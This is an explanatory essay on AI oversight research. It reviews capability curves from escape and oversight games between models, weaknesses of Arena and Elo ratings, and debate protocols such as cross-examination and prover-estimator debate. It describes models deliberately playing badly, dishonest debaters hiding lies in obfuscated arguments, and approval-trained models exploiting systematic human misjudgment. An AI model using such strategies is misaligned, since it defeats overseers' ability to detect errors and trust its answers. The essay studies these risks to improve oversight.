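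A bend could also come from models being unwilling to play their best. Engels and colleagues left Claude 3.5 Haiku out of the escape scenario because it often refused to play. Later models might refuse more often or deliberately play badly, and either would make the adversaries' line flatter than it would be if they played as well as they could.

### Where current models stand

The range of available models has grown since 2025. On November 22, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest rating on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, at 1,527 (Arena, 2026). That is 150 points above the best model in the 2025 experiments and 424 above the weakest. Researchers could now test a gap of roughly 400 points directly, but nobody seems to have checked the old fits this way.

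Researchers extending the curves would first have to rate the old and new models on the same scale. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats, a tenth of which it had started turning into comparisons between two models. These chats contain longer and harder requests, with more coding. Arena also had to correct for voters favoring the answer on the left, and for an advantage to models from the same company as the one that had answered earlier in the chat. A score of 1,377 may therefore not mean quite what it meant in 2025.

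The ratings may also miss much of the difference between today's best models. Arena rates Claude Fable 5 at 1,504, the older Claude Opus 4.6 at 1,503 and the newer Fable 5.2 at 1,502, which makes them almost evenly matched under the Elo formula. But in METR's pilot study, people worked about 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6.

Another measure of general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results from many benchmarks and would rank the models quite differently. In a ranking from about September 2026 in Epoch AI's *Models*, six of the top ten were OpenAI models, but Arena's top 15 in November had none. All of Epoch AI's top ten came out in March 2026 or later, while Arena's top ten still includes the older Opus 4.6. Switching from one measure to the other would change the size of the gaps and, for some pairs, which model counts as stronger.

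Arena's scores have also drawn criticism for how companies obtain them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Large companies also received far more of Arena's data, which can help them tune models to what Arena's voters like. More votes wouldn't fix these problems. The ratings Engels and colleagues used had margins of error of only two to eight points, so the main uncertainty is what the scores measure.

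Arena rates 427 models and no people, so anyone applying a capability curve to a human overseer would have to decide where the overseer belongs on the horizontal axis. Shlegeris's phrase "not that much smarter than humans" also has no agreed value in Elo points.

### Whether rating differences add up

The Elo formula assumes that rating differences add up. A player rated 400 points above another should win ten times for every loss. If Ann is 400 points above Ben and Ben is 400 above Carla, then Ann is 800 above Carla and should beat her a hundred times for every loss. Ratings over a wide range often depend on this assumption, because the strongest and weakest players may rarely meet.

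In some games, a single rating per player can't predict who wins because the results form a cycle, as when rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) find such a cycle among two versions of the Go program AlphaGo and a rival program, and propose giving each player extra numbers to capture it. Oversight could have similar cycles. One overseer might be good at spotting faulty arithmetic and another at spotting invented quotations, so the better overseer would depend on how the adversary cheats.

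Rating differences may not add up even when everyone agrees on who is better. *On the Limitations of the Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) shows that Elo can fail in simple games without any cycles. For example, suppose a coin toss decides one game in ten, and the better player always wins the rest. The better player then wins 95% of games, which corresponds to a rating difference of about 512 points. If Ann is better than Ben, and Ben is better than Carla, Ann still beats Carla only 95% of the time. Adding the two differences would give 1,023 points and predict that Carla beats Ann in about one game in 360, when she actually wins one in 20.

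The choice of formula matters most at the low failure rates that safety standards require. Arpad Elo's original chess system used a bell curve, which gives almost the same predictions as the modern formula when players are close in rating. For a player 274 points behind, the modern formula gives a 17.1% chance of winning and the bell curve gives 16.6%. But an overseer with a 1,600-point lead would lose one game in 10,000 under the modern formula and about eight in a billion under the bell curve. We can't tell from the measured games which formula is more accurate.

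Testing such low failure rates directly takes many games. Engels and colleagues ran 50 games of the escape scenario for each pair of models. An overseer that won all 50 could still have a true failure rate of about 6%. An overseer would have to win about 30,000 games in a row to show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 games.

### How well trends predict performance on tasks

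Extending a line also assumes that, as models become more capable, skill at overseeing or deceiving keeps improving in the same way. Trends have sometimes held up well, as with Jones's search curve for Hex, but Hex has fixed rules and a known best level of play.

The record is worse for language models. Researchers can often predict how a larger model's errors in guessing the next word will fall, but its performance on a particular task is harder to predict. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed earlier data and found predictable trends in only 39% of cases. Seemingly minor changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

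The straight line through the results of Carro and colleagues' model judges wrongly predicted that debate would make people less accurate. A forecast for human overseers based on games between models could also be wrong, since it too would extrapolate from model judges to human ones.

The simplest way to test forecasts without waiting for superhuman systems is to leave out the strongest models' results, fit the lines to the rest, and measure how far off the predictions are. This would show how reliable a short extension is, though it couldn't rule out a bend just beyond the newest model.

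### Time curves stop at human ability

A capability curve can gain new points as developers release stronger models. In Mafia and code review, the experimenter knows who the Mafia member is and whether the code contains a flaw, however clever the adversary was. But on a test like QuALITY, the ground truth comes from careful human readers. A time curve on such a test measures how much worse people do when hurried, and changing the time limit cannot extend it beyond what unhurried people can verify.

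The curve can't be extended to ever wider gaps by shortening the time limits, because accuracy would fall to chance, as it does in psychologists' experiments with very short deadlines. Someone judging a superhuman system may also lack the concepts its argument depends on. Hurrying people doesn't reproduce that, because a reader with 45 seconds still understands every word of the story.

Experimenters could produce a time curve for work beyond human ability by using tasks whose answers can be checked without human judgment. For example, they could have software check a formal proof of a theorem that nobody could have proved unaided, then ask people to judge an AI's informal explanation of the theorem. Forecasts can also be checked once the event has happened. But such tasks are unusual, and applying the results to questions of ethics or strategy, where there is no such check, would be another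 extrapolation.

### Proving that a judge can read very little

A mathematical proof can also support conclusions about systems beyond the data, because it can cover problems of every size. *Debate is efficient with your time* measures a judge's workload as the number of bits (single yes-or-no symbols) the judge must read to decide a debate correctly. It proves that this number grows only in proportion to log *n* for a question of *n* bits, for every problem that debate can efficiently decide. The problems debate can efficiently decide are roughly those a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would take an impossibly long time.

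The main tool is cross-examination. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the result of a long calculation made up of logic gates, each of which takes two bits and produces one by a fixed rule.

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate, ending with her answer.
2. Bob accepts her work or points to one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs.
3. The judge reads the location Bob gave. With *m* gates, this takes about log₂ *m* bits.
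4. The judge reads three more bits, which are Alice's values for that gate's output and its two inputs, and checks them against the rule.

If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one of her gates must be wrong, since everyone knows the original question and the rules. Bob wins by pointing to it. If all of her gates are right, any gate he points to will pass the check. The judge reads about 23 bits for a calculation with a million gates, and each doubling of the calculation's length adds only one bit, so a billion gates takes about 33.

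Earlier work showed that debate can settle harder problems, but the judge might have to do a long calculation on the transcript before deciding. In the new version, Alice also does the judge's calculation and Bob points to any mistake in it, so the judge again checks only one step.

The paper gives about 20 bits as the amount a judge would read for a million-bit question. That is close to the minimum, since a judge who read fewer bits couldn't reach every part of the question. The theorem allows a constant multiple of this number. For example, if the judge's calculation had *n*² gates, the judge would read about 43 bits, which is still very few.

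Marcellino's judges had to choose which claims to check, and they did worse with one or two checks than with none. In cross-examination, the opponent chooses what to check, and a single wrong step settles the whole dispute.

The proof depends on assumptions that real oversight may not meet. It assumes the debaters are all-powerful, so an honest Bob can always find the mistake. A realistic system could do this for an ordinary calculation by redoing it, but not for the hardest problems the theorem covers. The proof also assumes that the judge never misreads a bit or misapplies a rule. The question must be a precisely defined function with a yes-or-no answer, which includes "Does this program return 7?" but not "Is this plan good for humanity?"

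The theorem also guarantees only that a winning strategy exists for an honest debater, not that training will find it. The paper lists as an open problem whether debates between real language models show the same logarithmic growth.

### Lies that nobody can find

Dropping the assumption that debaters are all-powerful creates a serious problem. In many proposed debates, the debaters split a large claim into smaller ones and argue about one of those, repeating this until they reach a claim a person can check.

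*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a large code change. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value. The two debaters trace the function and find they disagree about what a software library does, which depends on the version installed. The judge can check the version without understanding the rest of the code.

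This works only if the reviewer knows where the problem is. In 2020, Beth Barnes described obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater splits a claim so that neither side can find the false part. In the standard example, Alice says that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors, and nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to find them. Alice divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and says that none contains a factor. Bob knows she is lying about at least one range but can't tell which.

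If each claim splits into ten and only one of the ten is false, an honest debater who guesses which one is false will guess correctly in all six rounds once in a million debates. The dishonest debater will almost always win, even though both debaters know the original claim is wrong. Barnes found arguments like this in experiments with human debaters.

In prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution, Alice is the prover, who splits the claim into parts, and Bob is the estimator, who gives each part a probability instead of having to find the lie. Alice then picks the part to discuss next and bets on whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. Her reward depends on how wrong he was. Later rounds compare his new estimates with his earlier ones, and in the last round a person judges the remaining claim.

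In the ten-part example, Bob can say that exactly one part is false, so each has a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know which one is false either, so whichever she picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is only ten points off. She earns little from her bet, and Bob doesn't have to factor anything.

But Bob could give the same answer when all ten parts are true. He would then be completely wrong about the original claim but only ten points off on each part. The protocol can't distinguish a true argument that depends on every part from a false one with a well-hidden mistake, so it rejects both.

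The honest prover therefore needs a stable argument, one in which small errors in the parts can't greatly change the conclusion. Suppose we conclude that a drug works if most published studies support it, and two thirds of them do. About a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority. This argument has a sensitivity of about 4, however many studies there are. If a conclusion requires all of its *q* parts to be true, as in a typical mathematical proof, its sensitivity is *q*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could use software to check mathematical steps and save this kind of debate for less exact evidence.

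Without a stable argument, a correct prover may lose, but an honest estimator can still beat an incorrect prover on average. Rejecting correct claims is safer than accepting incorrect ones, but it could exclude a lot of useful work, because a computer program or a long plan may depend on every step.

Under the theory, Bob needs computing effort "comparable" to Alice's, but the bound includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts in each claim. This factor is about 33,000 for five parts and about a billion for ten. The proof also doesn't provide a practical way to find Bob's strategy, because its method for constructing the strategy requires the correct answers. Training would have to find it instead, which Guan and Hou's experiments suggest may be difficult.

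Proofs can also be wrong. An earlier version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three of the current authors found and fixed the error. When a fitted line fails outside its range, however, researchers usually can't tell until someone collects more data.

### A simpler protocol, and a limit

Prover-estimator debate guarantees good results only on average over many questions, and Bob's best strategy depends on how Alice plays. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun et al., 2026) removes both limitations for the same class of stable arguments. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every individual question.

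In their protocol, Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can show that her argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a part at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, so he never has to know which part is false. They repeat this until a person can judge the remaining claim.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a statement and that a majority is enough. If the statement lacks majority support, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A paper picked at random from the 66 then has a slightly better than one in four chance of being one she is wrong about. If she had said that only 50 papers support the statement, a single error could change the result, and Bob could reject the argument as too sensitive.

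In general, if each round has a sensitivity of at most ρ and there are *d* rounds, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least

$$\rho^{-d}$$

If each of three rounds splits a claim into 99 parts, a person might have to judge any of 970,299 final claims. If ρ is 4, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a lie, so 191 debates would expose it with 95% probability, while an opponent who could always find the lie would need only one debate.

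Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can only ask people for judgments and can't inspect how they make them. The number of judgments it needs grows in proportion to ρ^*d*, which becomes impractical for very sensitive arguments, however clever the debaters are. Getting around this limit would require a different assumption, perhaps one that lets the protocol use more of Bob's own ability to solve problems.

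### When the judge makes mistakes

All of these results assume that the judge's final decisions are correct. Even rare random mistakes can make the developer reject most honest answers. Suppose people wrongly reject 1% of true claims, and the developer rejects Alice's answer if she loses any of the 191 debates. An honest Alice would win all of them only 15% of the time.

The developer would instead have to compare how often Alice loses. If people also wrongly accept 1% of false claims, an honest Alice would lose 1% of debates and a dishonest one at least 2.5%. Telling those rates apart with 95% reliability, whether she is honest or dishonest, would take roughly 760 debates, about four times as many as before. At a 5% error rate, the loss rates to compare would be 5% and 6.4%, and telling them apart would take several thousand debates.

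Repetition helps only if the mistakes are random. If most people misjudge the same claim in the same way, asking more of them will confirm the mistake. A dishonest debater could then build an argument from such claims. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that training a model for human approval can teach it to do this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as an unsolved problem.

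Stability gives some protection, since a few misjudged studies can't overturn a large majority. It doesn't help when people misjudge most of the studies or accept a bad rule for combining them. Before the debate starts, someone has to agree that a majority of published papers is good evidence. A debate can also do harm even if the verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that debaters can still choose which true claims to present and how to frame them.

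These proofs make the judge's accuracy on small, specific claims much more important than accuracy on the whole task, and a time curve can measure accuracy on such claims. Researchers could give people the kind of claim that remains at the end of a debate, such as which version of a library is installed, and test how their error rate changes when they have 30 seconds, two minutes or ten minutes. The curve would not need to be extended beyond human ability if the debaters had reduced the problem to claims that people can check. It is still unknown whether AI systems can do this for a superhuman plan without making the argument too sensitive or choosing claims that people misjudge.
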